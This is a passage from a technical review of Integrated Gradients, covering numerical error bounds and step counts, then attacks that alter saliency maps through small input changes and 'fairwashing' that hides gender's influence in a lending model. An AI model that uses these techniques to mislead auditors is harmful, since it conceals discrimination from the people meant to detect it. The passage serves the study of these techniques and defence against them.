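*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, which proposes a method called UNI for choosing baselines, gives a similar bound, M‖d‖²/(2B), but defines M incorrectly. It equates the derivative of the gradient along the path, the vector Hd, with the second derivative of the output along the path, the number dᵀHd. For x₁² − x₂², from (1, 0) to (2, 1), dᵀHd is zero but Hd is not, so the paper's bound wrongly implies that the sum is exact. Ten steps give scores of 3.1 and −1.1 instead of 3 and −1. The bound derived above gives 0.1 for each feature, which equals the error.

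The printed formula also counts distance twice, because dᵀHd already contains d twice. UNI's default baseline lies 0.25 from the input, so for a model with one feature the printed bound is a sixteenth of the correct one. The definition also omits the absolute value, which makes M negative if the output is levelling off along the whole path. Setting M to the largest ‖H‖ on the path would fix the formula, because |dᵢ| is at most ‖d‖ and |(Hd)ᵢ| is at most ‖H‖‖d‖. The paper uses its bound to argue that a path with low curvature needs fewer steps. If curvature is measured by dᵀHd, this holds for the total attribution but not for each feature's score.

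Even the correct bound can be very loose. For example, if f(t) = sigmoid(20(t − 0.5)), where sigmoid is the logistic function, the true change in f from t = 0 to t = 1 is 0.9999.

| Steps | Right-endpoint sum | Actual error | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.999 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.002 | 0.002 | 1.9 |

The slope has a narrow peak, reaching 5 at t = 0.5 and falling almost to zero near both ends. A single step uses only the slope at t = 1, so it misses the peak. With two steps, one point is at the peak, and the sum applies a slope of 5 to half the path. Ten points are close enough to trace the peak. The bound is still 1.9 with ten steps because it is calculated as if the slope changed at its fastest rate, in the same direction, along the whole path. Here the slope rises and falls symmetrically, so the sum's overestimates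 as the slope rises cancel its underestimates as it falls.

### Midpoint and trapezoid rules, and the effect of kinks

The midpoint and trapezoid rules are usually more accurate for smooth outputs. The midpoint rule takes the slope at the centre of each step. The trapezoid rule averages the slopes at the two ends, which requires B + 1 gradients in total. Both are exact if the slope changes linearly within each step, so their error depends on Kᵢ, the largest absolute second derivative of sᵢ along the path. The error is at most |dᵢ|Kᵢ/(24B²) for the midpoint rule and |dᵢ|Kᵢ/(12B²) for the trapezoid rule. Doubling the number of steps divides these bounds by four but only halves the endpoint bound. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) makes the same comparison between midpoint and left-endpoint sums, assuming the output and the path are sufficiently smooth.

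ReLU networks don't meet that condition. Their slopes are constant between kinks, so all three rules are exact on any step without a kink. On a step with a kink, the slope jumps partway through, so the rule applies the wrong slope to part of the step. That part can be as long as the whole step, so the error generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/B. If Vᵢ is the sum of the rises and falls in sᵢ along the path, the error is at most |dᵢ|Vᵢ/B for endpoint sums and half that for the other two rules.

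The table gives the error of each rule for a smooth function and a kinked one. Both outputs rise by exactly 1.

| Function | Steps | Right endpoint | Midpoint | Trapezoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x⁴, from 0 to 1 | 10 | +0.21 | −0.005 | +0.01 |
| | 20 | +0.10 | −0.001 | +0.0025 |
| | 100 | +0.02 | −0.00005 | +0.0001 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 3 | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| | 20 | −0.1 | +0.05 | −0.025 |
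| | 100 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.005 |

Going from 10 to 100 steps cuts the error of the midpoint and trapezoid rules by a factor of 100 for x⁴, but only by a factor of 10 for the kinked function. The error for the kinked function also shrinks irregularly. For that function, going from 10 to 20 steps doesn't improve the endpoint sum, because the last sampled point before the kink stays the same.

Replacing ReLU with softplus restores the faster rates, but only once the steps are shorter than the smoothed kinks. For a single softplus unit applied to w·x, Mᵢ is at most |wᵢ(w·d)|β/4, so the number of steps required by the endpoint bound grows in proportion to β. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) likewise shows that, for a one-layer softplus network, IG converges in fewer steps when β is smaller.

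IG scores for a ReLU network can also be computed exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, find every point where the path crosses a kink, then take one gradient in each linear piece and multiply it by the length of the piece. Using a black baseline, they did this for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how many samples each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact scores.

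| Network | Linear pieces on the path | Left endpoint | Right endpoint | Trapezoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These figures are averages over images, excluding those that needed more than 1,000 samples. The trapezoid rule needed 17% to 39% fewer samples than the left-endpoint sum. In every network, though, it was less accurate than the endpoint sums for some images. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoid rule as the default.

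### The completeness gap

Users of IG can't normally compare their scores with exact ones, but they can check the total. The completeness gap is the absolute difference between the sum of the approximate scores and f(x) − f(b). Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compute this gap and add steps if it is too large.

The approximate scores add up to an endpoint sum for the integral of g′, the slope of the output along the path. The gap between this sum and the actual change in output is therefore the numerical error in the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also proves this. The error is at most the largest |dᵀHd| on the path divided by 2B, although this scalar second derivative does not bound the error in each feature's score.

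A large gap shows that at least some scores are wrong. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate, because a score that is too high can offset one that is too low. For x₁² − x₂² on the path above, the gap is zero for any number of steps, although both scores are wrong. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that the gap is only a lower bound on the features' combined error.

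The completeness check can miss large errors in practice. For each CIFAR-10 image, Sotoudeh and Thakur used a step count at which the attributions approximately added up to the change in output. Compared with exact scores, the attributions still had mean relative errors of 25%, 24% and 45% in the three networks. They also found that some step counts were accurate only by luck, so five samples might give an accurate result but four or six a very poor one. For the sample counts in the table above, they therefore required the error to stay below 5% with up to five additional samples. The same precaution would make the completeness check more reliable, but it wouldn't help if the errors cancel at every step count.

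The check also can't show whether there are enough steps if the estimator forces the scores to add up to the right total. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a transformer's output to its layers, credits each step with the observed change in output instead of multiplying a slope by a distance, so its scores add up correctly with any number of steps. Rescaling ordinary IG scores to match the total would have the same effect.

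On a path without a simple formula, part of the gap may come from estimating how fast each feature moves along the path. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) has to make this estimate, which adds an error that ordinary IG doesn't have. It reports the gap for each sample.

### How many steps people use

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they describe as highly nonlinear. UNI's default is 15, and its experiments also compare 1 and 30. A low number is easier to justify for UNI than for ordinary IG, because UNI's baseline is close to the input and the error bound is smaller when that distance is short. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200 steps for IG and for most of the path methods it compares.

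Language models can need more integration steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) measured the completeness gap at nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The gap changed little beyond about 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. Qwen converged more slowly and less regularly, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it.

The number of steps needed also depends on what the scores are for. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses IG to help detect text that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. Its measure of how well the scores identified the altered words stopped improving after 25 steps. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.803 at 10 steps to 0.839 at 100, while computing time per sample rose from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds.

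### Uneven steps

For a fixed number of gradients, the approximation is better if more of them are taken where the slopes change quickly. In an endpoint sum with uneven steps, each step adds an error of at most half its squared length times the largest |(Hd)ᵢ| within it. With many steps, the sum of these bounds is smallest when the density of points is proportional to the square root of |(Hd)ᵢ|. The best positions differ between features, but all features have to share the same gradients.

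Swain and Singhi chose the positions using an average over pixels. They measured how fast the slopes changed on 200 ImageNet images, picked the positions that minimized the bound, and reused them for about 40,000 images. In Inception-v3, the slopes changed fastest around α = 0.1, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognize. The table shows the completeness gap as a fraction of the change in output.

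| Samples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal steps | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Uneven steps | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

Uneven steps helped a lot at 16 samples but hardly at all at 128, where the average gap was still above 5%. Walker and colleagues also concentrate samples where the output changes quickly, and they report that doing so matters for their own method but has only a minor effect on ordinary IG.

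Feng and colleagues go further by designing the network so that a few gradients give exact scores. They use Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule with unevenly spaced points and matching weights. With m points, it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1, so two gradients are enough for x⁴, whose slope has degree 3. Their network, which classifies graphs such as molecules, replaces ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned parameter. With four such layers, the output is a polynomial of degree at most 16, so its slopes have degree at most 15 and eight points give exact scores apart from rounding error. The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard graph network's on all five benchmarks. Exact scores aren't guaranteed for ReLU networks or softmax probabilities.

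*XU-RS* (2026) varies the number of integration points from one baseline to another instead of varying their spacing along a path. It compares a language model's prompt with 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 28% of the gradients needed for a run with 2,048 points for every baseline. That figure excludes earlier calculations and checks, and the paper does not include such a run to judge the accuracy against.

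### Numerical error and the choice of division

Using more steps brings the sum closer to the integral, but it doesn't test whether the integral divides the output correctly between the features. For x₁x₂ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the endpoint sum gives each feature 0.55 with 10 steps and 0.505 with 100, and it converges to ½. The path that moves x₁ first gives exact scores of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which the sum along the straight line won't approach however many steps it uses.

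*IDGI* (2023) distinguishes the numerical inaccuracy of the sum from the noise that it argues each step adds to the explanation. Swain and Singhi instead attribute the noise in saliency maps largely to inaccurate sums. Computing the same map with several much larger step counts can help show which account applies in a given case. If the individual scores, and not just their total, stay the same, the remaining noise is probably part of the exact IG map.

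Changing the weights along the path can change the value the sum converges to. Uneven spacing still gives IG, because each slope counts in proportion to the length of its step. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over baselines drawn from the straight path, and proves that this is equivalent to multiplying the slope at α by the probability that the baseline lies before α. For a linear model with uniformly drawn baselines, the scores add up to half of f(x) − f(b), and using more steps does not fix this.

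## Changing an explanation by a small change to the input

Besides causing errors at a single input, curvature makes explanations change from one input to the next. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image imperceptibly so that the saliency map highlights something else while the model's output stays the same.

### Two nearby inputs with opposite explanations

A function of two features is enough to show the effect:

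g(x₁, x₂) = (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)).

This function is a smooth version of max(x₁, x₂) that approaches the maximum as β grows. It equals x₂ plus the softplus of x₁ − x₂, and its gradient is (p, 1 − p), where p is the logistic function of β(x₁ − x₂). The larger feature therefore has the larger slope, and if β is large, a tiny change in x₁ − x₂ can swap the two slopes.

The inputs (1.02, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.02) have equal outputs because g is symmetric in its two features. The table compares their explanations, using (0, 0) as the baseline for IG.

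| Explanation | Input | β = 100 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1.02, 1.00) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.505, 0.495 |
| | (1.00, 1.02) | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.495, 0.505 |
| IG | (1.02, 1.00) | 0.73, 0.28 | 0.513, 0.498 |
| | (1.00, 1.02) | 0.28, 0.73 | 0.498, 0.513 |

At β = 100, changing each feature by 0.02 moves most of the gradient from one feature to the other. The IG scores also swap, though they are less lopsided. At β = 1, neither explanation changes much.

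### Attacks that disrupt the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter a classifier's explanation map. They let each pixel change by at most ε and required the predicted label to stay the same. They took 300 small steps and kept the image whose map differed most from the original map.

Three attacks each used a different measure of how much the map changed. The first lowered the share of the total score held by the k pixels that had ranked highest. The second moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. The third raised the scores in a region chosen in advance. In one example, it shifted the map for a correctly classified image of a truck to a cloud above the truck.

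Ghorbani and colleagues ran the first two attacks on 512 ImageNet images that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They attacked the gradient map, IG with 100 steps, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference image backwards through the network. Both attacks changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did. IG was the hardest of the three to attack.

Even random noise that changed every pixel by +8 or −8 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255) left, on average, fewer than 30% of the original top 1,000 pixels in the new top 1,000, for all three methods. But the overall shape of the maps did not change substantially, so the overlap between top pixels can make a map seem less stable than it looks to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change best.

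Ghorbani and colleagues explain the attacks with the Hessian, which is zero for a linear model, so an attacker can't change that model's saliency map. They name h(w·x) as the simplest model that an attacker could exploit, but this contradicts their own measure. If h is increasing, a change to the input can change only the length of the gradient, and they divide each map by the sum of its scores, which cancels any change in length. To change the normalized map, an attack must change the model's partial derivatives in different proportions.

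Their point about high dimension is more useful. Suppose a unit in the digit classifier computes w·x from 784 pixels, where w has length 1 and all its weights are equal in size. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε and matches the signs to the weights, w·x changes by 28ε. Random signs typically change it by only about ε. An attacker can therefore push units across their bends with a change that would do little if its signs were random. Maps for CIFAR-10 images, which have fewer pixels than ImageNet images, were harder to change. This fits the argument, although the networks for the two datasets also differed.

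The attack also needs to change the map without changing the prediction. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest, and found that the two could be perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the map and the prediction are vulnerable in separate ways, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. It does mean that the attacker has many ways to change the map without changing the prediction.

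Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken, because each gradient map correctly describes the slopes at its own input.

### Attacks that reproduce a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues set a harder goal: making the explanation of one image match a map chosen by the attacker. Their attack leaves the network's weights alone, unlike attacks that alter the model. It starts from an image x and adjusts a copy x′ by gradient descent to reduce the loss

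‖φ(x′) − φ*‖² + γ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖².

Here φ(x′) is the explanation of the altered image, φ* is the target map and F is the list of outputs for all classes. Minimizing the first term moves the explanation towards the target, while the second term penalizes changes in the outputs. γ sets the balance between them. The loss has no term for the size of the change to the image, so the change stays small only because the descent starts at x and takes small steps.

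Gradient descent on this loss requires the derivative of the explanation, which for a gradient map is the Hessian. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so the first term gives the descent no direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus during the optimization, usually raising β from 10 to 100 as it proceeds. They then test the finished image on the original ReLU network. The attack thus finds its way on a smooth surrogate but has to succeed on the real model. (Ghorbani and colleagues used the same substitution.)

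They attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet:

- the gradient
- gradient × input
- IG
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back layer by layer
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass

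The test of each method used 100 randomly selected images. The target map for each came from a second random image, so a picture of a dog might get the explanation map for a picture of a cat. For all six methods, the new maps closely resembled the targets, and the altered images closely resembled the originals. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was on the order of 0.001.

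The gradient attack gave comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 needed a larger β, which rose from 30 to 300, because the softplus network's map didn't resemble the ReLU network's at smaller values. Dombrowski and colleagues also applied the LRP attack successfully to a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

These results are strong evidence that a small change can replace one plausible map with another. They don't quite support the paper's claim that it can produce any map, because most targets were explanations of other natural images. The comparison also used absolute values scaled to the same total, so an attack did not have to match the signs or the overall size of the target scores.

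The IG result is also uncertain because Dombrowski and colleagues approximated the integral with 30 steps, so the attack optimized the 30-step sum rather than exact IG. They checked that the scores approximately added up to the output, but that check can miss large errors in individual scores. Recomputing the maps of the altered images with many more steps would show how much of the change also occurs with exact IG.

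Sarpong and Commey overstate the findings of both papers, claiming that even a tiny change to the input can change the map by an arbitrarily large amount. For a fixed ReLU network, the change in a gradient map has a maximum, because the network has a finite number of linear regions and its gradient therefore takes a finite number of values. Sarpong and Commey also include Grad-CAM, a method that neither paper attacked.

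### How level-set curvature limits the change

Dombrowski and colleagues use a theorem about the gradient map to trace their results to level-set curvature. The theorem assumes that the output stays exactly constant, so the altered image lies on the same level set as the original.

The theorem limits how far the gradient's direction, n = ∇f/‖∇f‖, can change. Take a softplus network and a small ball around an input p. Suppose that the part of p's level set inside the ball is connected, and that the gradient there is never shorter than some positive number c. Then for every other point q on that part of the level set,

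‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λmax| × D(p, q) ≤ βC × D(p, q).

Here λmax is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value on that part of the surface. D(p, q) is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface from p to q. The constant C depends on the network's weights and on c.

In the proof, differentiating the network twice by the chain rule gives the Hessian as a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the second derivative of that layer's softplus units, which is at most β/4, together with slopes of at most 1 and products of weights. The Frobenius norm of the Hessian is therefore at most βK, where K is a constant that depends only on the weights. Within the level set, the principal curvatures come from the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so they can't exceed βK/c, which gives C = K/c.

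The rest of the proof tracks how n changes along the surface. A short step of length s turns n by at most |λmax|s, so along the shortest route from p to q, n turns by at most |λmax| × D(p, q) in total.

For the function g, every quantity in the first inequality is easy to calculate.

| Quantity | β = 100 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest level-set curvature between the two inputs | 70.7 | 0.707 |
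| Geodesic distance | 0.0314 | 0.0283 |
| Theorem's limit on the change in n | 2.22 | 0.0200 |
| Actual change in n | 1.21 | 0.0200 |

The limit is almost exact at β = 1 and guarantees a stable explanation, but at β = 100 it is at least 2 and guarantees nothing, because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. The geodesic distance is also longer than the straight-line distance of 0.0283, because the level set bends. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the geodesic distance can be much longer than the straight-line distance on a sharply curved surface, so inputs that look alike can have very different explanations.

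### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem gives an upper bound, so low curvature keeps the gradient's direction stable over a short distance, but high curvature doesn't prove that anyone can manipulate the explanation. For example, the level sets of f = x₂ − 10⁻⁶ sin(10⁴x₁) are lines with very fine ripples. Their curvature reaches 100, more than g has at β = 100. Yet n never changes by more than about 0.02, because each ripple turns the gradient slightly one way and then back.

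For the same reason, the theorem shows only that a smaller β lowers the upper bound on the change in an explanation, if the weights and c stay the same. It doesn't show that a smaller β makes explanations more robust, although Dombrowski and colleagues say that it provably does. Experiments are needed to find out whether the change itself falls. Dombrowski and colleagues tested two defences, computing explanations with a small β and averaging them over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad).

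The second inequality is also extremely loose for deep networks. In each layer's term, the norms of that layer's weights and of all earlier weights appear twice. If a 16-layer network had weight matrices with a Frobenius norm of 10 each, K would be more than 10³², and the bound would be informative only over distances far smaller than the rounding error in a stored pixel value. The bound shows how β enters the problem, but it is too loose to certify a network like VGG-16.

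The requirement that the gradient stay away from zero excludes saturated regions. As the gradient shrinks, so does c, and the bound grows without limit. This reflects a real effect, since even a small Hessian can greatly change the direction of a very small gradient. The bound is infinite for an unmodified ReLU network because ReLU is the limit of softplus as β grows. The theorem therefore covers the softplus surrogate used to compute the attack but not the ReLU network on which the attack succeeds.

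Real attacks also keep the output only approximately constant, so the altered image usually lies slightly off the original level set. Normalized curvature covers this case. For a small step δ in any direction, the first-order change in n is the part of Hδ perpendicular to the gradient, divided by ‖∇f‖. If the model is smooth and its gradient is nonzero along the straight line between two images, the total change in n between them is at most the largest ‖H‖/‖∇f‖ on that line, multiplied by their distance.

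This inequality also gives a lower bound on curvature. If a change of length r to the image changes n by s, the normalized curvature must be at least s/r somewhere between the two images. For g at β = 100, s/r is 1.21/0.0283, or about 43, and the largest normalized curvature on the line is 70.7. A successful attack on the gradient's direction is therefore direct evidence of high normalized curvature, but high curvature alone is not evidence that an attack would succeed. Dombrowski and colleagues did not report the curvature of the networks they attacked, but they illustrated curvature with a contour plot of a random two-layer network.

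### How sensitive Integrated Gradients is

The theorem covers only the gradient map. An IG score depends on slopes along the whole path, so its stability depends on curvature all along that path.

Suppose feature j increases by a small amount ε while the baseline stays fixed. The end of the path moves by ε, and the point at α moves by αε. The slope for feature i at that point changes by about αεHᵢⱼ. IG averages these changes over α and multiplies by dᵢ. If i and j are the same feature, dᵢ itself also grows by ε, which adds ε times the average slope. Dividing by ε gives

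∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ = dᵢ ∫₀¹ α Hᵢⱼ(b + αd) dα, plus ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + αd) dα if i = j.

The factor α gives more weight to curvature near the input than near the baseline. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound with the same two parts for single-layer models.

Gradient × input multiplies dᵢ by the gradient at the input, so its sensitivity contains the term dᵢHᵢⱼ(x), which uses the Hessian entry only at the input. If that entry is constant along the path, the corresponding term for IG is half as large, because the average of α is ½. The function g is close to this case. At β = 100, moving the input from (1.00, 1.02) to (1.02, 1.00) raises the gradient × input score for x₁ by 0.78 and the IG score by 0.45.

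If the Hessian changes sign along the path, its effects partly cancel in the integral, which makes IG even more stable. This may be why Ghorbani and colleagues found IG the hardest method to attack, although they did not test this hypothesis.

An attack on IG that keeps the output constant can only redistribute the scores between features. By the formula, the sensitivities of all the scores to xⱼ add up to ∂f/∂xⱼ at the input, as completeness requires, so the total of the scores stays constant when the output does. Pixels that match the baseline are also hard to exploit. If dᵢ is zero, small changes to other pixels don't affect pixel i's score. The attacker has to change pixel i itself, and its new score is only that change times the average slope.

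But a stable gradient doesn't guarantee stable IG scores. Take

f = min(max(x₁, x₂), ½) + 0.1(x₁ + x₂),

with baseline (0, 0). At (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), the output is 0.699 and the gradient is (0.1, 0.1). The function is linear everywhere between these two inputs, so its level sets are flat there and the gradient doesn't change at all. IG nevertheless goes from (0.6, 0.099) to (0.099, 0.6). Early in the path, the output depends on whichever feature is larger, and the two paths run on opposite sides of that kink. Measuring curvature around the input would miss this completely.

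An attack can show only that an explanation changes by at least a certain amount. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) instead defines an upper bound on how much any perturbation of a given size can change an attribution. The bound covers the gradient, gradient × input and IG.

### Attacks on newer models

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeated a targeted attack on 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, using VGG-16. It compared the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, IG and LRP with its own method, SRD. In its goldfish example, the attack removed the evidence for the fish from the other methods' maps but not from SRD's. SRD's maps also stayed closest to the originals on two measures of similarity.

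Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together, are a better test of how much smooth units help, because they usually replace ReLU with a smooth function called GELU. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, note that the benefit of smoothing the units is therefore unclear for these models. GELU's second derivative peaks at about 0.8, the same as for softplus with β = 3.2. If smooth units were enough to make a map stable, explanations of vision transformers should be hard to change.

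Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, found otherwise. Their attack takes a single step and uses only the network's predictions and explanations, not its weights or gradients. For each image, they find the class with the second-highest probability and choose another image that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. They then faintly blend the parts of this second image with the highest positive scores into the first. They tested the attack on ImageNet images with ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using gradient maps, IG and a version of DeepLIFT, and compared it with Gaussian noise.

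The table gives their results for gradient maps when they blended in the top 10% of positively scored values. The change in the map is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, as a percentage of the original map's total. The change in confidence is in percentage points.

| Model | Weight of second image | Change in map: attack | Change in map: noise | Change in confidence: attack | Change in confidence: noise |
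| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 48.9% | 40.1% | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| | 0.09 | 68.3% | 59.6% | 3.94 | 1.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.03 | 49.8% | 23.6% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| | 0.09 | 93.4% | 52.4% | 2.94 | 0.75 |

On ResNet-18, the attack did only slightly better than noise, and it changed the confidence more. With DeepLIFT and only 1% or 5% of the values blended in, it did worse than noise. On ViT-B/16, it changed the gradient map about twice as much as noise did. Pesce and colleagues conclude that the transformer's predictions are more robust than ResNet-18's but its explanations are more vulnerable. The evidence that its explanations are more vulnerable is clear at the higher weight but not at the lower one, where the attack changed the two models' maps about equally. The measure Pesce and colleagues used also counts changes in the overall size of a map, which Ghorbani and colleagues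 removed by normalizing.

The result still counts against the idea that smooth units are enough to stabilize a gradient map. Pesce and colleagues didn't measure curvature, so their experiment can't show whether curvature caused the difference between the models. A transformer has other sources of curvature besides its GELU units, including the softmax functions that determine how much weight each patch gives to the others.

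Some users of transformers display the attention weights as an explanation instead of computing a gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of these attention maps depends on how concentrated the attention can become, not on input curvature. If a layer can put nearly all its attention on a few patches, an attacker can change its map more than that of a layer whose attention always stays spread out.

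Attacks on maps made without gradients also show that curvature is not always necessary. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The heatmap they targeted shows how similar each image patch is to a piece of text, according to the model's internal representations. Because this map is computed from the representations and not from their gradients, a small change to the image can alter it even where the model is linear.

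Babadi and Karimipour's attack is designed to move the heatmap towards an unrelated text, such as "ground", while keeping the predicted label, such as "bench", unchanged. Across three CLIP models and three sets of images, it changed the class probabilities by at most 0.004. The overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 means no change. These patches changed substantially on ImageNet, where the overlap was about half, but much less on the Flickr30k photographs.

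The paper is less convincing about which part of the attack causes the shift. It reports that removing the term that directly targets the heatmap almost eliminates the shift. But in its figures, the version without that term has the lowest overlap (0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack), which means its top patches changed the most. For gradient-based explanations of CLIP, the paper shows only example pictures, in which the maps are diffuse even before the attack.

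An attacker can also change the prediction while keeping the explanation in place. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) does this for models that classify sequences of measurements. On one dataset, it scored how well the IG explanation still picked out a chosen stretch of the sequence after the prediction had changed, with 1 being a perfect match. An attack on the prediction alone scored 0.183, and the combined attack scored 0.334. The match was still far from perfect, but the result means an unchanged explanation is not reliable evidence of an unchanged prediction.

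## Changing an explanation by altering the model

A model's owner can change its explanations, while keeping its predictions on real data the same, by adjusting the weights instead of the input. A bank might do this to hide discrimination in its lending model. Unlike attacks that alter the input, this method works even on models with no curvature.

### Hiding a feature in a linear model

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that decides on loans by logistic regression. The features are gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so the gradient shows that gender dominates. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. With v = (0, 0.4, −1), every applicant's feature vector x satisfies v·x = 0, so the bank can add 1000(v·x) to the logit without changing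 any decision. This changes the weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), so gender now looks irrelevant in the gradient.

More generally, if all the data satisfy v·x = c, the owner can add k(v·x − c) to the logit without changing any prediction on the data. The logit's gradient changes from w to w + kv, which points almost exactly along v when k is large. The logit is still linear, so its Hessian is zero and its level sets are flat.

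The IG scores change too. If the baseline and the input are both data points, then v·d = 0. Feature i's score for the logit goes from wᵢdᵢ to (wᵢ + kvᵢ)dᵢ, and these changes add up to k(v·d), which is zero. The table shows this for a man with an income of 0.5 and a baseline of a woman with an income of 0.3.

| Explanation of the logit | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
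| Gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Gradient, altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| IG, original model | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.82 |
| IG, altered model | 1.8 | 80.02 | −80 | 1.82 |

Both sets of IG scores satisfy completeness, so checking their totals doesn't distinguish the two models. Plotting the output along the path doesn't either, because every point on the straight line between two data points satisfies v·x = c, where the models agree.

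Gender's IG score is still 1.8, but it looks negligible beside 80 and −80. An auditor who added the scores for income and taxes would get 0.02 and discover the manipulation, though finding groups of features whose scores nearly cancel would be much harder among thousands of pixels. If another feature, such as the form of address (Mr or Ms), duplicated gender, the bank could also move gender's score onto that feature.

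The altered scores correctly describe the altered model. If we lower the man's income to 0.3 and keep his taxes the same, the logit falls by 80. The explanation misleads because no real applicant's income changes without a change in taxes. Whether it counts as faithful therefore depends on whether the test uses only realistic inputs.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) gives an even simpler example, with two digit classifiers that have identical outputs. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are the same, but gradient × input and IG from an all-zero baseline differ, because zero means black on one scale and white on the other. Their IG maps match if the baseline for both is a black image.

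### The general theorem

Machine-learning researchers often assume that real images lie on or near a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At each point, a manifold of dimension d in a space of D features has d independent directions along it (tangent directions) and D − d across it (normal directions). A model's predictions on the data determine its slopes only in the tangent directions.

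Anders and colleagues prove that the owner can choose the other slopes freely. Take any smooth function f on the manifold, and choose a slope for every normal direction at every point, varying smoothly from point to point. Then some smooth function F on the whole space equals f on the manifold and has exactly the chosen normal slopes there. (The manifold has to be properly embedded, a technical condition that rules out cases such as a surface with a missing edge.)

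The proof builds F from local pieces. Near any point of the manifold, we can choose coordinates in which the manifold is the set where the last D − d coordinates are zero. The local piece is

f(x₁, …, x_d) + v_{d+1}x_{d+1} + … + v_D x_D,

where each v is the chosen slope in that direction. The added terms vanish on the manifold, but their slopes do not. Anders and colleagues then blend the pieces, using smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. On the manifold, all the pieces have the same value, so blending them leaves the value unchanged. It also leaves the slopes unchanged, because the slopes of the weights add up to zero.

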